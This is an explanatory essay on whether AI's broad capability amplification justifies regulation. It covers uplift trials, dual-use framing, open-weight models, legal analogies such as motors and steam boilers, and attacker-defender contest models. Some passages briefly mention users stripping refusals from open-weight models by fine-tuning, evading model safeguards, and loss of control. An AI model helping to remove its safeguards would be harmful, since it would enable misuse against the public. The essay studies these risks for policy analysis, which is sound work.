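# Does AI's general-purpose capability amplification justify regulation?

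## What does it mean to say that AI amplifies capability in general?

General-purpose capability amplification means that one technology makes many users better at many tasks, whatever their aims. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT are the leading current example. The same program helps a nurse draft a letter and a fraudster polish a scam. Some people conclude that governments must regulate AI because it makes dangerous people more capable along with nearly everyone else. Others answer that it also helps the people who guard against harm.

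A very large number of people already have access to AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. AI's ability is harder to sum up in a number. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of steps on a computer with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Its evidence stopped in December 2025, and the leading systems can now handle tasks well beyond that length. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's September event, lists among the new products an always-on personal agent and a service that continuously scans a customer's code for security flaws and prepares checked fixes.

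### One technology, many uses

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it has uses in most industries, keeps improving for a long time, and makes further inventions possible. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI meets all three criteria.

That judgement was open to dispute not long ago. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) argued early on that language models, the systems behind chatbots, qualified, partly because so much new software could build on them. *Position* (2023) applied a stricter list from the economists Lipsey and Carlaw, under which only 24 technologies in history count, the wheel and the printing press among them, and objected that language models are not a single, recognisable technology. As a point about classification the objection may still stand. It does little to the argument about regulation, which needs only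 that very many people use the thing for very many purposes, and they now do. (Nor does the label settle how alarmed to be: Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose view the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarised, liken AI to electricity precisely in order to call it a "normal" technology.)

The generality comes from how developers build these models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with tools built for one task. To make a credit-scoring program, for example, a bank collects old loan applications, notes which borrowers repaid, and adjusts the program until it reproduces those outcomes. A language model's developer instead hides words in a vast body of text and adjusts the model until it fills the gaps well, without targeting any particular use. To fill the gaps, the model has to form an internal representation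 of how language works, which turns out to be useful for translating, programming, tutoring and many other tasks nobody trained it for. Anyone with suitable access can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, for purposes the original developer may not know about.

This generality creates two problems for a regulator. First, a language model is hard to evaluate because it has no single job to be tested on, and its scores on standard tests are often only loosely related to how it performs in real work. A bank, by contrast, can test its credit program on loans it held back from training, because each has a right answer. Second, the regulator must decide what a rule should apply to. A children's story generator and a coding assistant may run on the same model and share little besides its size and the computing power that went into it. Wang and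 colleagues think those features are poor proxies for danger and would rather have the law govern uses and their effects.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person performs a given task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use.

In a harmless example with invented numbers, a hundred club treasurers who aren't programmers each try to write a small program that matches their club's accounts to its bank statements. They have a search engine and online tutorials, and 20 succeed. Another hundred treasurers, drawn at random from the same pool, also have an AI system, and 50 succeed. The uplift is 30 percentage points (50 minus 20), or a ratio of 2.5 (50 divided by 20). The difference in points is the number of extra successes to expect per hundred attempts, and the ratio is the factor by which AI multiplies the success rate without it.

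With hard tasks, the ratio can be large while the gain is small. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The ratio is 10, four times the treasurers' figure, but the gain is 0.9 of a percentage point, or nine extra successes in a thousand attempts. How much those nine matter depends on the task, since nine more poisonings would matter far more than nine more working account programs. A claim of "tenfold uplift" is close to useless for policy if it leaves out the starting rate, the number of attempts and the damage from each success.

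The comparison group matters just as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The trial tested an unreleased frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, against what people could already do with the internet. The organisers invited over 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable red teams, testers who play the attacker. If they had compared the model with no tools at all, they would have credited it with everything a search engine can do.

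But the tools people would otherwise use keep changing, and for a billion people they now include a chatbot. If three successive models take the treasurers from 20% to 30%, then 40%, then 50%, each release adds only ten points, and no single release appears responsible for the total rise of thirty. Policy analysts face the same difficulty with marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what other available tools already allow. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one.

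Researchers disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance from AI access as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human involved. The paper also explains that random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled, so a plain comparison of users with non-users would mix those differences with the effect of the AI. Random assignment does not solve every problem, since members of the comparison group can still secretly use a chatbot.

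Real trials are also often small. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports one on a harmless task, rerunning the computations behind published research papers. AI agents helped people finish sooner and get unstuck more often, and the effect was statistically significant. But the trial covered only 20 papers and five participants, all of whom were coauthors of the study and knew when they had AI help. It is decent evidence that AI gives some uplift in this kind of work, but it tells us little about the size of the uplift elsewhere.

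### Better, more, cheaper

AI amplifies capability in three ways, and an uplift figure measures only part of the effect. People do better at tasks they already attempted, people who had no real chance at those tasks before can now attempt them, and each attempt takes less money or time.

The effects multiply. Suppose again that a hundred treasurers make one attempt each and 20 succeed. Better performance raises that to 50. If another hundred treasurers who would never have tried now make an attempt with the same odds, there are 100 successes. If an attempt then costs a fifth of what it did and everyone spends as much as before, the 200 treasurers make 1,000 attempts, of which 500 succeed. The total has grown 25-fold (2.5 × 2 × 5), although a trial would have reported a ratio of 2.5. A fall in cost of that size is plausible. 赛博禅心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to the intelligence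 of the company's GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, though the price of the model is only part of the cost of an attempt.

The calculation assumes that people keep making attempts, but real treasurers stop once they have one working program. Scammers sending messages and security teams looking for flaws in their own software do keep going. Reducing the time or money each attempt takes therefore matters most when people benefit from repeating it. A trial that gives each participant one attempt cannot show how many newcomers will make attempts outside the laboratory, or how often.

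### Dual use, attackers and defenders

A technology is dual-use when it serves both protection and harm, though lawyers often use the term more narrowly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise, where dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military applications. The agreement's software rules cover programs made specifically for weapons development and exclude software "generally available to the public". A public chatbot fits these rules badly because it wasn't made for weapons development and anyone can use it.

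A program that finds security flaws is the clearest example of amplification in the broader sense. An attacker can use it to find a flaw and break in, while a defender can use it to find the same flaw and fix it. Both may type identical requests until they find the flaw, so a developer can't simply remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one. How much each side gains depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending in a given field at given levels of effort.

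Fears about dual-use technology predate chatbots. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) recall that in 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a synthetic life form, and Congress held a hearing amid fears that hobbyists would soon make pathogens at home. They didn't, and most of them turned out to be still learning the basics. The episode is a good reason not to assume that a capability will lead to disaster, though it can't show that a later and different technology will turn out as harmless.

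### Open and hosted access

Who can use a model, and who can monitor that use, depends on where the model runs. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers, and users send requests through an app or their own software. The developer can watch for abuse, refuse a request, close an account, or quickly change the model for everyone.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) are public. Once developers release such a model, they cannot recall it. A user can fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests, then run it without anyone monitoring its use. The same freedom also has benefits, and Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, studying their flaws independently, and keeping sensitive data on one's own machines. Some developers offer intermediate levels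 of access, such as letting customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's computers.

Openness matters to the regulatory argument because limiting one model works only to the extent that people can't get a comparable capability another way, such as from a rival's product or stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025, and knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights up to then.

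### What people mean by regulation

"Regulating AI" can refer to measures ranging from mild, such as requiring someone to fill in a form, to severe, such as a prison sentence.

| Tool | What the law demands |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers report what a model can do, how they tested it and what has gone wrong; some versions add a public register of models |
| Testing | Developers or outside auditors check a model for dangerous abilities |
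| Liability | Those responsible for harm pay the people they harmed |
| Duties on users | People and firms follow rules for a particular use, such as hiring or lending |
| Access limits | Only approved people or countries get certain models, functions or chips |
| Licensing | Nobody releases a model without prior approval |
| Bans | Nobody builds or releases certain models at all |

The order is only rough. Ruinous damages in court may frighten a company more than a licence it can get in a week.

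Guha and colleagues considered disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing the four dominant American proposals in 2024, and noted more drastic calls to stop developing language models or to ban open ones above a certain capacity. Congress has considered most of this range in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a milder bill that includes transparency, incident reports and outside audits; none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A House draft covered by Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted both a legal duty of care and a power to stop releases. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed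 three bills that would set up a federal testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, is a full licensing proposal under which no advanced model could be released without approval.

### Misuse and loss of control

The argument from amplification is mainly about people deliberately using AI to do harm. Much of the public worry about AI is instead about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under malfunctions, a separate category from malicious use.

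Misuse and loss of control are separate grounds for regulating AI. If every user were honest and careful, the case from misuse would disappear, but the case from loss of control would remain. Loss of control would not be a concern if AI systems always did exactly what their users asked, but those systems would also obey a poisoner. Some measures, such as outside testing, help with both problems, while others help with only one. Checking customers' identities may keep a model away from a known criminal, but it doesn't protect against a system that its own developer cannot stop.

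## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

People usually make the case from misuse in three steps:

1. AI raises nearly everyone's abilities.
2. Some people will use their new abilities to do harm.
3. Therefore governments should regulate AI.

Both premises are true or nearly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The same premises are true of literacy. It raised nearly everyone's abilities, and forgers, blackmailers and propagandists have used it to do harm, yet almost nobody thinks governments should license reading. Electricity and computers fit the premises too. Philosophers say that an argument like this proves too much, because if it worked, it would also establish conclusions that almost everyone rejects.

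The objection shows that the two premises are not enough to justify regulation, but not that governments should leave AI alone. Explosives also made both miners and murderers more capable, and governments license them. Since the premises are true both of things that governments control tightly and of things they would be foolish to control, something else must separate the two groups.

### Motors, knives and blockchains

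Andrew Ng, who helped start the research team Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, distinguishes a technology from its applications. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from December 2023, the electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car containing one is an application. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a blender, but nobody can do that for a motor without knowing what it will drive. Writing in TIME in 2024 against a California bill that the governor later vetoed, Ng added dialysis machines and guided bombs as things a motor can power, and pointed out that no motor maker can guarantee that a customer won't use the motor in a bomb.

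Ng told the senators that he wanted rules for medical devices, lending software, self-driving cars and social media, and that the largest platforms should have to open themselves to outside scrutiny. But he opposed using a model's size, or the computation that went into it, as a measure of danger. He compared this with regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view had hardly changed by September 2026. European law had meanwhile taken the opposite approach. Constantin points to a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act that lists lower barriers to weapons and hacking alongside loss of control, a risk Ng dismisses.

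In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas disputes the claim that AI is a special case because its abilities are so new and so broad. He argues that even if AI has both qualities, neither is a reason to regulate it, because a rule has to aim at a particular harm. Blockchain, a kind of shared record that is very hard to alter, is also new and has many uses. Friends could use it to track who has borrowed whose books, which needs no law. Criminals could use it to launder money, but they already do that with cash, and governments responded by regulating laundering rather than banning cash. Similarly, the law forbids killing people with knives but allows shops to sell knives. The United States already treats software this way. Nuclear regulators oversee the code in reactors, aviation regulators oversee the code in aircraft, and no regulator oversees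 a student's tic-tac-toe program.

The knife example is less reassuring than it looks. Laws against murder work by punishing people afterwards and deterring others, so they do little about someone who doesn't fear punishment, and they come too late if a single crime kills thousands. The money-laundering example also has a problem. In a footnote, Arkoudas cites research finding that anti-laundering rules have an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, while compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered. If that is right, a rule can address a well-defined problem and still be terrible.

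Chatbots are hard to classify as either technology or application. Ng says a model becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. ChatGPT has no particular purpose, so it is more like a motor sold with a universal socket. Ng also thinks regulators should demand more of a company whose chatbot has 100 million users than of a research project with 100 testers. Such a rule would apply to the largest AI developers regardless of what their customers use the chatbot for.

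Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has run into the same difficulty. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang told an AI meeting held by King Charles in September 2026 that lawmakers should regulate products and not the technology beneath them. He also wanted strict testing in sealed laboratories before release, and made a comparison with an aeroplane engine that isn't ready. But an aeroplane engine is a component, and aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft.

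Some critics have since taken a more defensible position. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that the risk usually comes from particular capabilities and the conditions under which people can access them. He is open to identity checks for the most sensitive capabilities, similar to those banks must run on their customers, but opposes general oversight of AI systems, partly because it could slow the spread of defensive tools. This is quite different from regulating blenders, since whoever provides the model would be responsible for the identity checks.

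### Is AI a normal technology?

The motor comparison assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy depend on whether people accept that assumption. He counts Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI "normal", among those who do. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), holds that people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention. Others expect AI to write better AI, which then writes better AI again. Motors never designed their successors, and Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of such self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

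If Clark is right, a regulator who understands this year's model may know little about next year's, and the history of motors will be a poor guide. But whether AI is a normal technology does not by itself decide whether it should be regulated. An unprecedented technology can be one that no available rule would make safer, and normal technologies are often regulated. Thompson's own examples of normality include American meatpacking and coal mining, which went through a dangerous early period before regulation imposed order.

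Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group that included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave the critics a more practical reply in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They offered three reasons why rules should apply to the developers of the most capable models as well as to the people who use them.

- Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. The number of tasks a model might do well is too large to test exhaustively, and users keep finding new abilities after release, by wording requests differently or connecting the model to other tools.
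- Developers struggle to prevent misuse. People find ways around a model's refusals, and the same paragraph may be an office memo or propaganda depending on facts that the developer can't see.
- Models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 but using one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Within about a week of Meta announcing its LLaMA model, which it shared only with approved researchers, users had posted the weights on several websites.

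These reasons show a gap in the rule about applications. Regulators can inspect a hospital or a bank because they know where it is and its managers want to keep it open. A terrorist cell hides and does not try to follow regulations. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for developers, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences.

Anderljung and colleagues could not say how large the gap is. They accepted that the models then in use did not appear to have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on the scale they had in mind, and they defined frontier models partly by what such models *might* turn out to do. They also acknowledged that researchers disputed whether abilities really emerge suddenly. The spread of models both supports and weakens the case for regulation. They estimated that other developers commonly reproduced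 or improved on a new result within one to two years, so a rule that binds only the first developer may provide only a year or two of delay.

Jeremy Howard (2023) answered them the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others and can't hurt anybody until someone uses it, so developing one is harmless and the law should deal with use. This argument is too hasty, because thieves can take a model before its release and nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards. The last moment at which a rule would help may therefore come well before the harmful use. Howard's other argument is better. No one can guarantee that a general-purpose device will never do harm, just as no one can build a computer that can't send a blackmail note. A government that insisted on a guarantee would have to keep the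 public away from full models, which would leave enormous power with a few companies and with anyone ruthless enough to steal from them. Anyone who argues for strict rules has to count this concentration of power among the drawbacks.

### What the law already does

Arbel, Tokson and Lin noted in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that policymakers were increasingly looking to regulate AI as a technology, but that computer scientists dominated the discussion and legal scholars had so far contributed little.

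Existing law mostly favours Ng. Courts are reluctant to blame the maker of a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses for what a customer does with it. As Wang and colleagues point out, telephone makers aren't held responsible for crimes that people arrange by phone. American law also has a "component parts doctrine", under which the supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part is defective, if building it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in that work. The doctrine suits motors well because an engineer can take a broken blender apart and see whether the motor or the lid was at fault. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, so nobody can cleanly separate what the original developer made from what the customer did to it. And when a customer uses a hosted model to commit a crime, the developer is running the model at the time, whereas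 a motor maker doesn't run the motors it sells.

Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, when rules on uses are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They cite nuclear power as a field where waiting for the damage to occur would be absurd. But they warn that companies will design products to avoid a technical definition. When European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be as risky or riskier.

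The computing threshold in the Californian bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, had a similar problem. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) take this as a sign that training computation is becoming a less reliable guide to ability, because models can also improve by "thinking" for longer when they answer. This supports Ng's complaint about horsepower fairly well. But Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies (the motor company in Ng's analogy), for example those spending above a certain amount a year on AI research. They prefer this to regulating uses, which they think can burden every business that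 adopts AI.

### The case of the steam boiler

Steam power is a counterexample to the claim, stronger than Ng's, that governments never regulate a general-purpose technology as such. Its central component, the boiler, often exploded. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 of perhaps 280 passengers dead or missing. Congress passed a law that year requiring inspections, but it left words such as "safe" undefined, and each inspector decided for himself. A much more exact law in 1852 listed the materials that makers could use for boilers, required a test with pressurised water, and set out how to check the safety valves.

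So Congress did regulate the component, including the metal used to make it. The precedent is limited, though, because these laws covered boilers on boats but not those in mills, and Ng could fairly call a steamboat an application. The rules on boilers were also not enough. The 1852 law did not forbid captains to race. In 1865 the *Sultana*, with more than 2,400 people aboard and a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 or more. An 1871 law finally resolved the problem by creating a national inspection service and letting inspectors limit passenger numbers, so it governed how people used the boats as well as how they built them.

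Boilers were also unusually easy to regulate. A weak boiler can burst whatever its owner intends, and an inspector can test it before the boat leaves so that the owner can repair it. No such test exists for harms that depend on the user's intentions. Boiler regulation is therefore a better precedent for rules against malfunction, including loss of control, than for rules against misuse. It is still a counterexample to the claim that general-purpose technologies are never regulated.

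### Five missing premises

The simple argument can be repaired by adding what it leaves out. Suppose that AI raises nearly everyone's abilities and that some people will use them for harm. Suppose also that:

1. Expected harm rises even after counting what defenders gain.
2. The model in question adds harm beyond what its substitutes already allow.
3. Private parties, such as developers, customers and insurers, will not correct the problem themselves.
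4. Some available rule would reduce the harm.
5. That rule costs less than it saves, and does better than milder alternatives.

The conclusion is then that government should adopt that rule, which is much more specific than "regulate AI". It also relies on the principle, which most people accept, that governments should adopt rules that do more good than harm and more good than the alternatives. Someone who thinks publishing software is a right that no such calculation can override will reject the argument even if all five premises are true.

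AI can add harm on balance even when withholding one model would prevent little of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that some kind of crime costs a country $100 million a year without AI. AI then helps both criminals and their targets, and the cost settles at $130 million. Premise 1 is true, since AI has added $30 million of harm on balance. But if the government withheld one particular model, most of the criminals would switch to a rival's product, and the cost would fall only to $124 million. Withholding this model therefore can't save more than $6 million a year, however strict the rule.

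The value of a rule is the harm it prevents minus what it costs, including paperwork, delay and the honest uses that people give up. Protection that defenders lose is already counted in the crime figures, so it shouldn't be subtracted again. Suppose a licence for that model would prevent $5 million of harm and cost $4 million, a gain of $1 million. If compulsory testing would prevent $3 million of harm and cost $1 million, a gain of $2 million, the licence would be the wrong choice even though its benefits exceed its costs.

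A rule covering every comparable model could save more, because criminals couldn't switch to another one. In principle it could save up to the full $30 million, minus whatever harm the open-weight copies already in circulation make possible. This is one way to handle the problem that many small additions can amount to a large one, because the regulator compares applying the rule to all such models with applying it to none, rather than asking each developer whether its own product made the difference.

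Strictly speaking, premise 5 could support the conclusion by itself. A medicine that saves far more people than it kills may still need a rule about doses, and AI might likewise reduce harm overall and still need some rule. But amplification is supposed to be the reason a rule would do any good. A rule may prevent little further harm if defenders gain more than attackers, the same ability is freely available elsewhere, or developers are fixing the problem anyway.

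A rule can also reduce harm but impose burdens that outweigh the benefit. In 1865, after fatal accidents with heavy steam vehicles, Britain required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle, and set a speed limit of 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns. The law presumably prevented some accidents, but by the 1890s it also applied to much lighter and safer cars, and Parliament did not raise the limit to 14 until 1896.

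### Running the argument twice

The rebuilt argument fails, without any need for a study, when it is applied to the electric motor and the kind of harm that people fear from AI. Burglars can use power tools, but so can locksmiths, and nobody has shown that motors help crime on balance. A criminal who couldn't buy one motor would buy another or take one out of a washing machine. No rule on motors could separate those used in dialysis machines from those used in bombs, and requiring a licence for each motor would burden every maker of fans and refrigerators while preventing almost no harm.

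A frontier model can't be dismissed so easily, or convicted so easily either.

| Premise | What reasoning alone can show | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm rises on balance | Both sides gain, so the answer could go either way | Actual attacks and losses in each field, as well as test results |
| 2. The model adds harm beyond its substitutes | It adds little if a free rival can do the same | Comparison with rival and open-weight models, repeated as they improve |
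| 3. Private parties won't correct it | Victims are often strangers to both developer and user, so neither bears the full cost | What developers, insurers and courts already do |
| 4. Some rule would reduce the harm | A developer can refuse or monitor requests to a hosted model | How many people evade the rule or switch to another model |
| 5. The rule is worth its cost and beats milder ones | A rule that prevents nothing can't be worth paying for | Compliance costs and lost uses, with the same figures for milder rules |

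On the first row, the two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests, at least about computer security. Ng told the Senate that if AI makes security flaws easier to find, the defender has the advantage because they can patch them. He allowed for an exception when a state with advanced AI attacks a regional bank that has nothing comparable. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that AI could help defenders more, provided they find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Evidence about how fast ordinary organisations patch their systems would presumably change both views.

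They disagree more about disasters that take many steps. Ng compared a chatbot's advice on bioweapons with its advice on winning an Olympic medal, which amounts to finding a good coach, training hard and hoping for luck. He suggested listing the steps to a catastrophe, estimating the chance of each, and multiplying the chances together. In his example, human extinction by a rogue AI takes three steps, with chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100, so the overall chance is 1 in 10 million.

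The method is sensible, but its result is sensitive to general-purpose amplification, which can raise the chance of success at several steps at once. In an invented plot with three steps, each has a 1 in 100 chance of success once the previous one has worked, so the whole plot has a 1 in a million chance. A tool that doubles the chance at one step doubles the total, but a tool that doubles it at all three makes the total eight times as high, or 1 in 125,000. Defenders, however, need to block only one step. If they can hold one step to a tenth of its original chance while AI doubles the other two, the plot becomes less likely to succeed than it was before AI (0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 times the original chance). Whether such a step exists, and whether anyone is guarding it, will differ from one field to another.

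The amount of evidence needed depends on the rule. Justifying a licence that could hold up every release for a year would require good figures in all five rows, which nobody has at present. A duty to report test results and accidents is much less burdensome and would supply some of the missing figures. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of rules for frontier developers, at least for now, is arguably to help society find out how large the risks are. A reporting duty could be worth having for that reason even if the reports turned out to be reassuring.

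## If attackers and defenders both improve, do the effects cancel out?

The first premise of the repaired argument is that AI raises expected harm even after counting what defenders gain. A common reply is that attackers' and defenders' gains cancel out, so homes are as safe as before if burglars and locksmiths both become three times as good at their jobs. Whether that is right depends on how ability turns into success. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that gives an attacker's chance of success from the effort or ability of both sides.

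### Two formulas

Let A be the attacker's strength and D the defender's. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two formulas for the chance of success. The ratio form, which most economists were using at the time, is

A^m / (A^m + D^m)

and the difference form is

1 / (1 + e^(−m(A − D)))

where e is a constant, about 2.718. In both formulas m determines how much a given advantage counts, and equally strong sides each have a 50% chance.

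Suppose that m is 1 and that AI triples the strength of both sides.

| | Attacker's chance, ratio form | Attacker's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|
| Defender stronger, before AI (A = 1, D = 2) | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Defender stronger, after AI (A = 3, D = 6) | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Attacker stronger, before AI (A = 2, D = 1) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Attacker stronger, after AI (A = 6, D = 3) | 0.67 | 0.95 |

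In the ratio form, the tripling cancels out because the top and bottom of the fraction both triple. In the difference form, it favors the stronger side because the gap between the two sides grows from 1 to 3. The tripling therefore helps a bank whose security team is already stronger than most hackers, but it raises the chance of a break-in from 73% to 95% for a small clinic that is already weaker than the hackers.

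Even "improve equally" is ambiguous. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* (2012) that multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged in the ratio form, whereas adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged in the difference form. In the ratio form, adding 3 to each side turns strengths of 1 and 2 into 4 and 5, and the weaker attacker's chance rises from 33% to 44%. The ratio form becomes the difference form if strength is measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as an equal step. Choosing a formula therefore partly means choosing a scale, and hacking ability has no natural scale. Anyone who says that the gains cancel has to say what is equal (money saved, tasks finished, points on a test) and why that quantity determines who wins.

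Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like an ideal battlefield, with uniform terrain, full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He preferred the difference form when there are refuges, information is poor and the winner can get tired or distracted. The ratio form also implies that a side making no effort loses everything to an opponent who makes any effort. In the difference form, a defender with a strength of 0 still holds off an attacker with a strength of 1 about 27% of the time. Computer networks have plenty of refuges, such as offline backups, and attackers often don't know where the valuable data is. That seems to favour the difference form, but this is reasoning by analogy rather than measurement.

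The claim fails under either formula if only the attacker improves. With A at 3 and D still at 2, the attacker's chance is 60% in the ratio form and 73% in the difference form. This can happen because a hospital with old software and no security staff may take years to adopt tools that a criminal can adopt in an afternoon.

Both formulas also assume that an attacker's tools don't change how well the defender's tools work. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono 2026) drops that assumption in a modified ratio form, where AI both strengthens attacks and helps attackers evade the defender's AI. For example, if an attacker used to break in 20% of the time, and AI doubles the strength of the attack while the defender's new tools make the defense four times as strong, the attacker's chance falls to 11%. If the attacker learns to evade half of what the new tools added, the defense is only 2.5 times as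 strong as before, and the chance is 17%. The defender is still safer than before, but by much less. Attackers also gain more from evasion when the defender has spent more, so each further dollar of defense tends to be worth less relative to a dollar of attack.

Bono's main result is that an organisation with many things to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, gets less from its security spending as their number grows if a warning from one doesn't help to detect attacks on the others. In the extreme case, the spending achieves almost nothing. The number stops mattering if every warning helps everywhere. These results depend on curves that Bono assumed rather than estimated from real attacks, but they do show that two sides with equally good AI can end up in very different positions depending on how the defender uses information.

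### The same success rate can mean more harm

Contest success functions give the chance that an attack works. What people care about is the harm, which also depends on how many attacks there are and how bad each one is:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this formula to each route by which criminals might use AI for cyberattacks. It then subtracts from each result the harm expected on that route without AI, and adds up the differences.

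Suppose criminals attempt some kind of fraud 300 times a year, a third of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The annual harm is $1 million. AI then strengthens both sides equally, so the success rate stays at a third, as in the ratio form. But AI also halves the cost of an attempt, and criminals with the same budget now make 600. The harm doubles to $2 million, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

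To get back to $1 million, defenders would have to cut the success rate to a sixth. In the ratio form with m at 1, that means being five times as strong as the attackers instead of twice as strong. Defenders would need to improve 2.5 times as much as attackers just to keep the harm where it was. (They could also reduce the damage. A firm that can restore its files from a backup loses much less to an extortionist.)

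Attackers don't always make more attempts when each one becomes cheaper. A fraudster may run out of targets or keep the savings. But *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives a reason to expect some crimes to increase: human labour has limited how many people an attacker can target. Software that writes the messages removes much of that limit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related point that attackers lack the capacity to exploit all the flaws in organisations with outdated security. Some of those organisations have presumably been safe only because attackers didn't have time to target them.

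The most detailed attempt to quantify this is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. It used four risk factors, counting the number of attackers and the number of attempts separately. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated total risk. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, which is sensible given how new the method is. Still, its finding about the four factors is a reason not to judge risk from success rates alone.

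Some risk estimates deliberately leave out AI's effect on the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, using the example of a novice who tries to make a dangerous pathogen. It assumes a fixed number of attempts a year and lets the AI affect risk only through the time an attempt takes. This keeps the arithmetic manageable, but it leaves out people who would never have tried without AI.

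Attackers decide how hard to try, too, and may not try at all. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes an attacker and a defender searching for the same flaw. In this model the attacker gives up if

defender's search speed × defender's speed at ending a break-in > value of a break-in × attacker's search speed / cost of searching

If AI triples both search speeds, both sides of the inequality triple and the gains cancel out. But if AI also halves the attacker's cost of searching, the right-hand side doubles as well. A defender who had been just strong enough to deter every attack would then face an attacker who gets in first about 29% of the time. The defender could restore deterrence by ending break-ins twice as fast.

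### Offense first, defense later

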